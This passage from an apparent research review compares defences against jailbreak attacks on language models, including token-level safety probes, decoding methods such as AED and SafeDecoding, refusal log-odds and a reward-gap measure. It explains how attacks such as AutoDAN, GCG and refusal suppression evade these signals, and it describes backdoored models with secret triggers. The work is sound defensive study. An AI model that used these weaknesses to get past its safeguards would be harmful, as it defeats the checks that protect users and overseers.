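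*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method with seven jailbreak attacks on 520 harmful requests. The share of outputs that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe rose from 31.0% to 80.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 12.3% to 93.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Self-judgement can work less well than the averages suggest. Under the DRA attack, which disguises the harmful request, it raised Qwen's share of safe outputs only to 41.3%, compared with 93.7% for Mistral. The high rates that Phute and colleagues found on hand-picked answers therefore don't carry over to every combination of model and attack.

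### Reading the hidden state at each token

When a model judges only its finished answer, any harmful text already exists by the time it is judged. Zeng and colleagues instead take a signal at every token from the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at each position. They use the hidden state from the top layer, which the network then turns into logits.

Their classifier subtracts the average hidden state u from the current one, h. It then keeps only a few principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, and takes a weighted sum:

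score = W · Vᵀ(h − u) + b

Here V contains the chosen directions, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The training data are just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Their labels describe the requests, not the answers, so the classifier learns to detect harmful intent.

It does this very well on similar requests, with an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 across five models on sets of requests from outside the training data. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to steal a car in a video game, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Qwen2.

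The results were stranger when Zeng and colleagues applied the classifier to the answers. Many tokens in refusals of harmful requests fell on the harmful side of the boundary, while tokens in compliant answers fell on the harmless side. Taking these labels at face value would mean treating a refusal such as "I'm sorry" as harmful and the burglary guide as harmless.

One explanation is that the hidden state reflects whether the model is treating the request as something to refuse, more than whether the text is harmful. If so, the score is close to the "refusal direction" that other researchers have found inside networks, and a successful jailbreak would lower the signal that a defender hopes to use.

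The defence still works because it compares possible next tokens instead of relying on the boundary. At each step it takes the most probable tokens, scores the hidden state that would follow each one, and selects the token with the highest score. The paper describes this as choosing less harmful tokens. That description makes sense only because of the reversal, since tokens leading towards a refusal score higher when the request is harmful.

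In one example, an answer began "The best way of stealing a car is" and then advised against it. A single check at the first token would not have allowed this change partway through the answer.

Vicuna-7B's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 42.3% to 5.3%, and its refusals of harmless ones fell from 2% to zero. Llama 2 no longer complied with any harmful requests, and its refusal rate on harmless ones stayed at 32.5%. This is a much better balance between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones than explicit judgement achieved on the same requests. However, the three harmful test sets contain plain requests, so the scores do not show how reliable the signal remains under a jailbreak prompt.

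Zeng and colleagues also note that the classifier can choose only from the most probable candidates. It has nothing safe to select if none of them leads to a refusal, and it cannot select a helpful answer to a harmless question if they all lead to refusals.

Scoring several candidates with the full network is slow. Vicuna-7B produced 41.68 tokens per second without a defence and 21.25 with this one. A faster version used a small added network to predict the hidden states and produced 73.17 tokens per second. Its classifier works from an estimate of the model's internal state, and compliance with harmful requests was slightly higher, at 5.3% against 4.0% for the slow version.

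### Measuring the probability of a warning

Zhao and colleagues observed that jailbroken models sometimes write harmful instructions and then add a disclaimer. They suggest that these models retain some awareness of safety, but that the tendency to continue fluently suppresses it. Their method, SafeProbing, also works while the model is writing, but uses token probabilities instead of hidden states.

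At selected points, the method takes a copy of the partial answer and adds the words "Note that this is". It then measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If this phrase has k tokens, d₁ to d_k, the score is

L_disc = −(1/k) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | prompt, partial answer, "Note that this is", d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A low score means the warning fits the text well. A score of 2.0 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.14 per token, and a score of 0.07 to about 0.93. If the score falls below a threshold, the system stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

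The score depends heavily on when the check is made. In one answer about identity theft, it was 4.37 after the introduction and 0.07 in the middle of the harmful instructions. The answer closed with a paragraph on protecting people from the crime, which raised the score to 5.29, so the finished answer would have passed the check.

This happened often with Qwen. Under the AutoDAN-Turbo attack, 26.7% of its outputs were safe without a defence, 28.8% with one check at the end and 93.1% with checks at 5% of the token positions. For Mistral, one final check raised the figure from 15.2% to 86.9%, and checking during the answer raised it to 98.8%. Part of the gain comes from more chances to cross the threshold, which should also increase false alarms.

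These figures come from a version with some extra training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on about a thousand examples to give the warning a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. The original model writes the answer and the fine-tuned copy scores it, so this is not strictly self-evaluation.

The untrained models are more informative about what chat models can already do. The table gives their average share of safe outputs under three attacks and the number of harmless XSTest questions the method refused.

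| Threshold | Qwen: safe outputs | Qwen: harmless questions refused | Mistral: safe outputs | Mistral: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |

The signal exists before the extra training. With a threshold of 2.0, that training raised the share of safe outputs to 93.1% for Qwen and 97.8% for Mistral, and reduced refusals of harmless questions to 18 and 11, respectively.

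Results were weaker for some other models under DRA. On a smaller set of harmful instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced safe outputs in 48% of cases with the untrained method and Qwen3-8B in 50%, compared with 8% for each without a defence. Training raised these figures to 75% and 69%.

The score also depends on the wording of the warning. On harmful answers that AutoDAN elicited from Qwen, the median score was 0.35 for "illegal and unethical" but 2.15 for "against the law". With the threshold at 2.0, a defender using the second phrase would miss more than half of these answers. The defender could choose a new threshold for each phrase, but the raw score reflects the model's preference for certain words as well as its assessment of the content.

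SafeProbing made answers take 1.12 times as long when it checked 5% of positions, and 1.48 times as long when it checked 20%, as in the main experiments. Explicit judgement made them take 1.30 times as long, so SafeProbing was faster only when checking 5%.

Zhao and colleagues' account fits the competing objectives hypothesis, since it describes a tendency towards safety that is outweighed by a tendency to continue. However, the added words themselves make a warning much more likely, so a high probability of a warning after them shows that the model can recognise where one belongs, but doesn't show that a tendency to refuse was active before the researchers added those words.

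### Scoring answers on both aims

All the signals so far concern safety alone. *SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment; Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) has a model score its own answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, then uses the scores to train it, giving safety priority. In some experiments, honesty replaces harmlessness.

For each prompt, the model writes several answers and scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness. It then writes an improved answer based on all of them and scores that too. The method ranks the answers by harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. An answer that scores 9 for harmlessness and 6 for helpfulness therefore beats one with 9 and 4, and both beat one with 7 and 9. These rankings become training pairs for a method related to DPO.

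Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can show whether an answer is safe but useless, useful but unsafe, or good on both counts, which the Competitive Index cannot. However, they apply to finished answers and don't measure how close the model came to writing a different one. A model can also write an answer and then give it a low score for harmlessness.

The self-scores are noisy, so Huang and colleagues discard many of them. They keep a prompt's answers only if the improved answer beats every earlier one on both aims. They then calculate the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of how much the two scores vary:

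D = Var(a) · Var(b) − Cov(a, b)²

Here a is the harmlessness score and b is the helpfulness score. The method discards the answers when D exceeds a set limit, which suggests unstable scoring, or when D is zero, which the paper treats as uninformative.

D can also be zero when the trade-off is perfect. Suppose three answers have harmlessness scores of 9, 7 and 5 and helpfulness scores of 3, 5 and 7. Each gain in one score comes with an equal loss in the other, so D is exactly zero. The first filter also removes any prompt on which the model failed to improve both aims together. This may be sensible for training, but the remaining data leave out many of the prompts where the two aims conflict most.

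Huang and colleagues checked Mistral-7B-Instruct's scores against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, on 400 samples. They added samples to the comparison in order, starting with those whose scores varied least. Agreement between the models dropped sharply once the comparison included more than 32% of the samples, so on the rest, Mistral's scores are a poor substitute for a stronger judge's.

The training nevertheless improved both harmlessness and helpfulness on the main test set, with GPT-4o as the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. Without the filters, the scores were 9.77 and 6.99, so most of the gain in helpfulness did not depend on the filters.

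The improvement did not fully carry over to other data. When the researchers trained Llama on one dataset and tested it on WildGuard, its harmlessness score rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

### Can a model that fails to refuse be a reliable judge?

Any form of self-evaluation might fail for the same reason the model failed to refuse, because the model that judges the answer usually has the same weights as the model that wrote it.

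The competing objectives hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still judge its own output correctly, particularly if the same model judges the text without seeing the jailbreak prompt. Judging a harmful text need not involve the conflict between following the instruction and being safe. When someone asks the model whether such a text is harmful, the correct reply, "Yes", does both.

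Mistral's results fit this argument. Without a defence, only 12.3% of its outputs under attack were safe, but having it judge its own outputs raised this to 93.6%, which means it caught about 93% of its harmful answers. Its average quality score on ordinary instructions fell only from 4.38 to 4.12 out of 5, so it wasn't calling everything harmful. Qwen was initially better at refusing but caught only about 71% of its own harmful answers. The two models judged different texts, so these figures don't establish that Mistral is the better judge.

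Mismatched generalization strengthens the objection. If safety training never covered a certain kind of text, the model may fail both to refuse it and to recognise it as harmful. Removing the prompt helps when the answer is in plain language, but much less when the answer itself is in an unusual form. Qwen's low score under DRA could be a case of this, but the score alone doesn't show why the judge missed so many answers.

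There is little direct evidence on whether models are worse at judging their own text than other models' text. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments on factual accuracy, models of every size were better at sorting correct from incorrect answers when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it may be overconfident about them. In Phute and colleagues' test with the question last, each judge caught 49 of its own 50 harmful answers and all 50 of the other model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

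A fairer test would have several models judge the same answers, including some written by each of them, and record both misses and false alarms. A judge that is a different model from the writer would not share its weights, but it may still share its blind spots if the two were trained on similar data.

A model that judges safety accurately can still be easy to jailbreak. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that models with stronger safety judgement can also be more vulnerable to attack, based on tests that included 30 open models.

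## Using both signals while the model writes

Alignment-Enhanced Decoding (AED) combines the Competitive Index with the post-alignment logits. At each token, the index determines how much weight to give the logits computed without the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues designed this to leave ordinary answers unchanged and reduce the prompt's influence when the list of plausible next tokens becomes unusually long.

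### The algorithm step by step

At each step, the software computes both the ordinary logits, L_model, and the post-alignment logits, L_post. It finds the top-p set for each, with p₀ at 0.9, and divides the two counts by S_t to get I_model and I_post. It then computes a mixing weight:

c = σ(S_t × (I_model − I_post − B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. B is a constant, and a larger B makes the defence intervene less. The weight sets the balance between the two sets of logits:

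L_AED = (1 − c) × L_model + c × L_post

The software applies the softmax, samples a token, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. After 30 tokens it stops mixing, and the model continues as usual.

Multiplying by S_t undoes the earlier division, so the formula is simpler than it looks. If S_model and S_post are the two Candidate Counts, then

c = σ(S_model − S_post − B × S_t)

Suppose that S_t is 10, B is 1 and S_post is 5. The table shows how c depends on the ordinary count.

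| S_model | c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000008 |
| 2 | 0.000002 |
| 13 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.88 |
| 45 | almost exactly 1 |

Four extra tokens take the weight from 0.12 to 0.88, so in practice the defence is either off or on.

The counts of 2 and 45 come from the two invented distributions used earlier to test the index. The count of 2 came from an even split between refusing and complying, where AED corrects nothing. The count of 45 came from a model certain to comply and unsure only of the wording. AED almost ignores the user's prompt there, although the model's objectives don't conflict. A harmless request whose reply could begin in many good ways could have the same effect.

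At the first token, L_post does not depend on the request, so S_post is always the same. The defence therefore starts with a fixed cut-off on S_model for each model. The paper's histograms of Candidate Counts suggest that S_t was about 26 for Llama-3, 14 for Guanaco, 13 for Llama-2, 11 for Vicuna and 3 for Gemma, because the bin edges are mostly 1, 2, 4 and 10 times these numbers.

The value of B is unclear in the paper. Liu and colleagues report choosing B = 1 × S_t, which would multiply S_t by itself in the formula above. For Llama-2, S_model would then have to exceed S_post by about 169 tokens for c to reach 0.5. They probably meant that the whole offset equals S_t, as in the worked example.

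### Does a safe token have to gain probability?

Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that AED makes a safe token more likely under attack. Take a safe token v and a harmful token w. Let a be the harmful token's lead in the ordinary logits and b the safe token's lead in the post-alignment logits:

a = L_model(w) − L_model(v)

b = L_post(v) − L_post(w)

After mixing, the safe token leads by c × b − (1 − c) × a. The two tokens are level when

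c_e = a / (a + b)

and the safe token is ahead at any larger c. If a is 3 and b is 1, they are level at c = 0.75. At c = 0.9 the safe token is 1.8 times as likely as the harmful one, and at c = 0.5 the harmful token is 2.7 times as likely as the safe one.

The numerator in the printed formula has the wrong sign, which makes c_e negative whenever the harmful token starts ahead. This is a slip, since the correct formula follows from the preceding line of the paper.

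The argument also assumes that b is positive, which is a larger gap. After an agreeable opening, b may be negative, and then no value of c between 0 and 1 puts the safe token ahead.

Even when b is positive, the safe token can overtake a harmful token and still lose probability. Suppose a safe token, a harmful token and a greeting have logits of 1, 3 and 0 with the prompt, and 2, 1 and 6 without it. These numbers satisfy all the paper's assumptions. But as c goes from 0 to 1, the safe token's probability falls from 11% to 2%, because the greeting takes almost all the probability. This could easily happen at the first token, where the model has no question to answer without the prompt.

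Liu and colleagues argue that c always exceeds c_e under a jailbreak, because competition drives I_model towards infinity. A far smaller I_model would be enough for c to exceed c_e, but the index still has to rise, and it almost never did for Gemma under AutoDAN.

### Rejection rates with and without the defence

The main experiment tested the five models described earlier against four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, refusal suppression, and an in-context attack (ICA), which puts a worked example before the request. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused, first without AED and then with it.

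| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | ICA | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 75.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 79.5 | 100 → 100 | 54.0 → 91.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.0 → 93.6 | 45.5 → 76.3 | 0 → 95.0 | 43.6 → 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.3 → 85.0 | 74.0 → 90.0 | 96.0 → 100 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 62.0 → 80.0 | 22.0 → 34.0 | 92.0 → 98.0 | 92.0 → 94.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 66.0 → 86.0 | 40.0 → 76.0 | 100 → 100 | 89.0 → 89.0 |

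The refusal rate rose in 17 of the 20 combinations and fell in none. The weakest result was for Gemma under AutoDAN, where about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The formula would predict this, since AED rarely intervenes at the first token if the attack has left the model confident about how to begin. The rise from 22% to 34% could also be partly chance, since on 90 prompts it would be only about 11 more refusals.

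If AED works by responding to the index, it should block a larger share of the successful attacks where high index values are more common. Across the ten combinations of a model with GCG or AutoDAN, the correlation between the share of high index values and the proportional fall in successful attacks is 0.57. It drops to 0.12 when the combination of Gemma and AutoDAN is excluded, so the apparent relationship depends almost entirely on that one case.

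AED caused few extra refusals on harmless prompts. Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 2.5% to 3.0% on exam questions and from 8.5% to 9.0% on general instructions, while Vicuna's did not change. Guanaco's rose the most, from 2% to 8% on general instructions. By comparison, Llama-3 refused 33.3% of general instructions when it used explicit self-judgement as its defence.

The design guarantees some of this, because S_t comes from the same datasets. With B at 1, c is at most 0.27 at the first token for any calibration prompt, and usually far lower. Liu and colleagues also measured only refusals, but a model that briefly loses information about the question might give a wrong answer without refusing. They could have checked this easily, because the exam and mathematics questions have known answers.

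With AED, generation took 1.04 times as long for both Llama-2 and Vicuna, compared with 1.18 and 1.46 times, respectively, for explicit self-judgement. AED's overhead is small partly because it makes the second calculation for only 30 tokens.

### Problems with the rejection rates

Liu and colleagues report using 90 prompts per dataset, but several of their percentages don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 90. For Llama-2, the AutoDAN rates of 43.5% and 79.5% and the GCG rate of 92.5% correspond to whole numbers out of 200. The rates for explicit self-judgement on the same model do correspond to whole numbers out of 90. The paper may therefore compare defences on different sets of prompts.

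The bigger problem is that they counted refusals using a list of phrases that includes "As a" and "Please note that", which are common in ordinary answers. They also had GPT-4 rate 50 answers per condition for harm, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and some ratings are hard to reconcile with the refusal counts.

| Model and attack | Refused with AED | Harm without AED | Harm with AED |
|---|---|---|---|
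| Llama-2, GCG | 92.5% | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2, AutoDAN | 79.5% | 3.43 | 2.47 |
| Vicuna, GCG | 93.6% | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 76.3% | 4.11 | 1.64 |
| Vicuna, ICA | 95.0% | 4.32 | 3.05 |

If Vicuna had really refused 95% of the ICA prompts and each refusal had scored 1, the average harm score could not have been above 1.2, even if every other answer scored 5. The actual average was 3.05. For Llama-2 under GCG, refusals rose by 17 percentage points but the harm score barely moved. Many of the counted refusals were probably harmful answers that contained a listed phrase.

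GPT-4's ratings have a weakness too, because GPT-4 was instructed to consider how well the text met the user's needs, which mixes helpfulness with harm. Still, the large drops for Vicuna under GCG and AutoDAN are good evidence that AED blocked some attacks.

The comparison with other defences is less convincing. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-2 with a perplexity filter has a rejection rate of 0% on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, although Llama-2 with no defence refuses all of them. They seem to have counted only the prompts that the filter stopped, not the model's own refusals. In *SafeDecoding*, which counts both, adding a perplexity filter to Vicuna leaves the success rate of AutoDAN attacks unchanged at 88% and cuts that of GCG attacks from 100% to zero.

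### Does the index do any of the work?

AED might succeed because of the index, or because mixing in the post-alignment logits helps regardless of the index's value. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare AED with a version that uses the same c at every step. Liu and colleagues do not report this test, but they report two others, both on Llama-2 under GCG.

In one test they varied B. The rejection rate was 95% at half the usual value, 92% at the usual value and 80% at twice the usual value. At 100 times the usual value it was 75%, about the same as with no defence. This confirms that the post-alignment logits matter, because the benefit disappears when their weight goes to zero, but it does not show that the weight needs to vary with the index.

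The other test varied p₀.

| p₀ | Rejection rate with AED |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. But at a p₀ of 0.1, any token with a probability of at least 10% fills the set by itself. The count would be 1 in both of the paper's example distributions, one for a jailbreak prompt and one for a harmless greeting, so the index would be the same for both. Yet AED did best at this setting.

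When both counts are 1, the formula gives the constant c = σ(−B × S_t). If S_t was also 1 at this p₀, c would be 0.27 at nearly every step, making this setting effectively the missing fixed-weight test. If S_t had stayed at about 13, c would have been close to zero and AED would have had almost no effect. The paper does not give S_t at this p₀, so this is only an inference. The differences between settings are also small, and rates such as 99% cannot come from a single run on the reported 50 prompts. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the claim that the index is what makes the defence work.

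The index may matter more for harmless prompts. A fixed weight of 0.27 would partly hide the question from the model in every conversation, which could make ordinary answers worse. Neither test includes harmless prompts, so we don't know whether the settings that blocked the most attacks also harmed ordinary answers the most. A fair comparison would use a fixed weight that matches AED's quality on harmless prompts, then check which version blocks more attacks.

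### A defence with a fixed weight

SafeDecoding also changes next-token probabilities, but it does not measure conflict. Its developers first make an expert model, a copy of the original with extra safety training. They ask the original model to answer 36 harmful requests, use GPT-4 to keep only the refusals, and train the copy on them.

When a user sends a prompt, the software computes the probability of each next token under the original model, p, and under the expert, p′. It keeps tokens that rank highly in both lists and gives each one the value

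P = p + α × (p′ − p)

SafeDecoding then rescales the values so that they add up to one. The weight α is 3 for every prompt. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.5 and 0.3. SafeDecoding gives "Sure" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.5, so a modest difference between the models reverses the order of the two words. On a harmless prompt, the two models should largely agree, which keeps p′ − p close to zero and changes the probabilities little, so the method adapts to the prompt even though α is fixed.

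| | AED | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of scores | Same model without the prompt | Expert model with the prompt |
| Extra training | None | Fine-tuning on refusals |
| Weight | Depends on the Candidate Counts | Fixed |
| Tokens changed | First 30 | First 2 |
| Generation time, Llama-2 | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| Generation time, Vicuna | 1.04 times | 1.07 times |

*SafeDecoding* reports that attack success on Vicuna fell from 100% to 4% under GCG and from 88% to zero under AutoDAN. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. But because the method changes only two tokens, the model can still comply after refusing, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. AED keeps changing tokens for longer and might catch some of these reversals.

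Liu and colleagues left SafeDecoding out of their main comparison because they could not reproduce its results. When they used it to defend Llama-2 against 50 AutoDAN prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens, the average harm score was 3.92, compared with the published score of 1. They suggest that the original evaluation did not fully account for the entire responses.

Response length is unlikely to be the only reason. In *SafeDecoding*, AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of prompts against Llama-2 with no defence. Liu and colleagues report 56.5% for the same model and attack, so the two teams must have used different prompts or settings. Liu and colleagues' score of 3.92 with SafeDecoding is also higher than the 3.43 they found for Llama-2 with no defence. Either SafeDecoding made the model more harmful or, as seems more likely, something went wrong in the reproduction.

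### Independent and adaptive tests

As of October 2026, AED appears to have had no published independent test and no adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Adaptive testing matters because an attack that leaves the model confident should get past AED, as AutoDAN seems to have done with Gemma, though it was not designed to.

SafeDecoding has received more attention than AED. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares 16 defences, including SafeDecoding and two forms of self-evaluation but not AED. In one comparison, SafeDecoding reduced over-refusal from 8.0% to 6.4%, but attack success was 4.5%, slightly higher than the 2.5% with no defence. *TERM* (2026), on a newer defence, also omits AED. Its two decoding baselines are ROSE, which steers away from what the model would write under a deliberately unsafe instruction,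 and Self-CD, which compares the model's output with and without an emphasis on safety.

*SecDecoding* (2025) builds on SafeDecoding. It steers a larger model using the difference between a small base model and a small safety-trained one. The paper reports attack success rates near zero with little loss of helpfulness. Unlike a Candidate Count, the difference between the two small models indicates which tokens safety training favours.

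### What a successful defence can show about a measure

A defence can work even if the measure that controls it does not measure what its designers think it does. Like AED, *LightDefense* (2025) adjusts its strength according to the model's uncertainty, but in the opposite direction. It treats lower uncertainty as a sign of greater harm, while AED intervenes more when the list of plausible tokens is longer. Both papers report that their method outperforms earlier defences.

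The two defences may measure different kinds of uncertainty. The first-token results of Candogan and colleagues, described earlier, support AED's interpretation. But if defences can succeed with opposite interpretations of uncertainty, their success is weak evidence for either one.

Other defences can block attacks by shifting the next-token probabilities, without an index of conflict. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises tokens that the pretrained model favours. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer, from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than one or two points.

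A defence can also reduce attack success by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, both harmful and harmless. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) calls this a safety shift and distinguishes it from harmfulness discrimination, where the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests widens. It found a safety shift in defences that add a safety reminder or retrain the model, and better discrimination in defences that rewrite the user's request.

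With AED, refusals rose sharply under attack and hardly at all on harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts were exam questions and school mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from jailbreak prompts, and almost any signal that responds to unusual text would separate them. A stronger test would use harmless questions that contain alarming words, and harmless requests placed inside the same jailbreak texts. If AED intervened as often on those harmless requests as on real attacks, the index would be detecting the jailbreak text rather than a conflict over whether to help.

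## Scoring refusal against compliance in token odds and rewards

Some measures, unlike the Candidate Count, compare refusal directly with compliance. Refusal log-odds use the probabilities of the first token, the reward gap uses the probabilities of whole answers, and reward models give each answer separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Refusal log-odds

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, needed a quick way to estimate whether a model would refuse. They were comparing many candidates for an internal direction that controls refusal, and writing a full answer for every prompt and candidate would have been slow. Instead, they look only at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. They choose a set R of tokens that usually begin the model's refusals, add up their probabilities and take the log-odds:

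P_refusal = Σ pₜ, over all tokens t in R

refusal log-odds = log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal))

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, the result is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2.

If the two probabilities are reversed, it is log(0.9/0.1) = +2.2.

A positive value means the model is more likely to begin with a refusal token than with anything else. The measure also ranks the invented distributions from the Competitive Index discussion more sensibly.

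| Distribution | Competitive Index | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant token at 0.99, refusal token at 0.01 | 0.1 | −4.6 |
| Refusal token at 0.50, compliant token at 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fifty compliant tokens at 0.02 | 4.5 | −∞ |

The even split now has the value closest to zero, and the fifty interchangeable openings count as certain compliance. In a real model, softmax gives every token some probability, so the last value would be a large negative number instead of minus infinity.

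If a prompt raises the logit of every refusal token by k and leaves the other logits unchanged, the log-odds of refusal rise by exactly k. A failed attack with log-odds of +3 would therefore have had to lower the refusal logits by another 3 to bring the chance of a refusal opening down to 50%. Wei and colleagues had no way to measure how close a failed attack came to succeeding, but log-odds provide one, at least for the first token.

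### The choice of refusal tokens

Arditi and colleagues use very short lists of refusal tokens. For Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma, the only token is "I", as in "I cannot". Qwen's list also includes "As", because some of its refusals begin "As an AI".

Gemma 2B generally begins its refusals with "I", and for plain requests, log-odds based on that one token separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. But "I" can also begin a helpful reply, and a jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play a character may make such openings more common.

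The choice of refusal tokens greatly affects the log-odds. In the Llama-2 distribution that Liu and colleagues published for a jailbreak prompt, "I" had a probability of 0.26 and "Sorry" had at most 0.008. The log-odds of refusal are −1.0 if "I" is the refusal token and −4.8 or lower if "Sorry" is. The same distribution can therefore suggest a fairly close contest between refusal and compliance or almost none, depending on the token chosen.

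Some jailbreaks, such as refusal suppression, directly lower the probability of the listed refusal tokens, even if the model then refuses in different words. The log-odds would fall without the model becoming any more likely to answer.

The other side of the ratio is also a problem because it includes every token that is not on the refusal list. Greetings and meaningless text therefore count against refusal as much as "Sure" does. Adding a list of compliant openings would let researchers compare the two groups and report how much probability falls outside both.

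A cut-off of zero for the log-odds of refusal doesn't match how the software selects tokens. At temperature zero, the model picks the single most probable token. If the refusal token "I" has a probability of 0.45 and the rest is spread over many other tokens, the log-odds are −0.2, but the model begins with "I". If two refusal tokens have 0.3 each and "Sure" has 0.4, the log-odds are +0.4, but the model begins with "Sure".

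Arditi and colleagues call the measure a proxy, and for their main results they generated answers of up to 512 tokens. They used the measure to filter their validation and test data, dropping harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero. This filtering makes sense for studying clear refusals, but it would be a mistake for studying conflict because it removes harmful requests that the model is inclined to answer and harmless ones that it is inclined to refuse.

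### A reward implied by training

The reward gap, which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) call ReGap in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, measures how much training has favoured a harmless answer over a harmful one. It compares two complete answers, so it doesn't need a list of tokens.

The calculation needs a reference model, which is ideally the model as it was before alignment training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same for the reference. The best possible trained model is then

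π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

So the probabilities under the fine-tuned model π and the reference model π_ref determine the reward, up to a scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. Xie and colleagues call log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward. They apply it to any model fine-tuned from a reference, including models trained without an explicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if fine-tuning made it much more likely.

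The reward gap is the implicit reward of the harmless answer, y⁺, minus that of the harmful answer, y⁻:

Δ(x, y⁺, y⁻) = log[ π(y⁺|x) π_ref(y⁻|x) / ( π(y⁻|x) π_ref(y⁺|x) ) ]

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt. This is the main reason to use the gap instead of a single reward, which would shift with Z(x) when a jailbreak changes the prompt.

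A negative gap means that training has favoured the harmful answer. Xie and colleagues call the reward misspecified when this happens, and treat a gap close to zero as a warning too. But a negative gap does not mean that the model is more likely to write the harmful answer, as these invented cases show. Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.

| Reference: refusal | Reference: harmful answer | Trained: refusal | Trained: harmful answer | Reward gap |
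|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.001 | +6.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +4.6 |

When the gap is −0.5, the trained model is still three times as likely to refuse as to write the harmful answer. When the gap is +4.6, the harmful answer is five times as likely as the refusal, although training greatly reduced those odds.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

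Δ = log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

The gap is the trained model's log-odds of refusing rather than complying, minus the reference model's. This matters for the competing objectives hypothesis because the reference model has also learned the pretraining patterns that favour continuing after an agreeable opening, so the subtraction removes much of their effect. An attack that relies mainly on those patterns could succeed while the gap stays positive.

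A gap near zero is also ambiguous. Training may have made both answers more likely by the same amount, which would suggest competing objectives, or it may have had no effect on prompts of this kind. In the second case, the trained model behaves like the reference, and the cause is closer to mismatched generalization. Xie and colleagues include noisy preference data and prompts outside the training data among the causes of misspecification, so they don't present the gap as a measure only of conflict.

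### How well the reward gap separates vulnerable prompts

Xie and colleagues first tested the gap on five versions of Llama-2-7B in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model had its own trigger, a secret string of text that makes it give harmful answers when included in the prompt. For each model, the gap was negative on about 20% of prompts with no added text, about 40% with the other four models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

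The 99% partly reflects the choice of answers, because the model itself wrote each harmful answer with the trigger present. Averaged over the answers a model writes to a given prompt, the implicit reward equals the KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. Using these harmful answers therefore helped make the gap negative. By the same reasoning, the implicit reward on prompts without added text should favour the harmless answer, which the model wrote in response to those prompts. One in five of these prompts still had a negative gap, so a detector with a threshold of zero would raise many false alarms.

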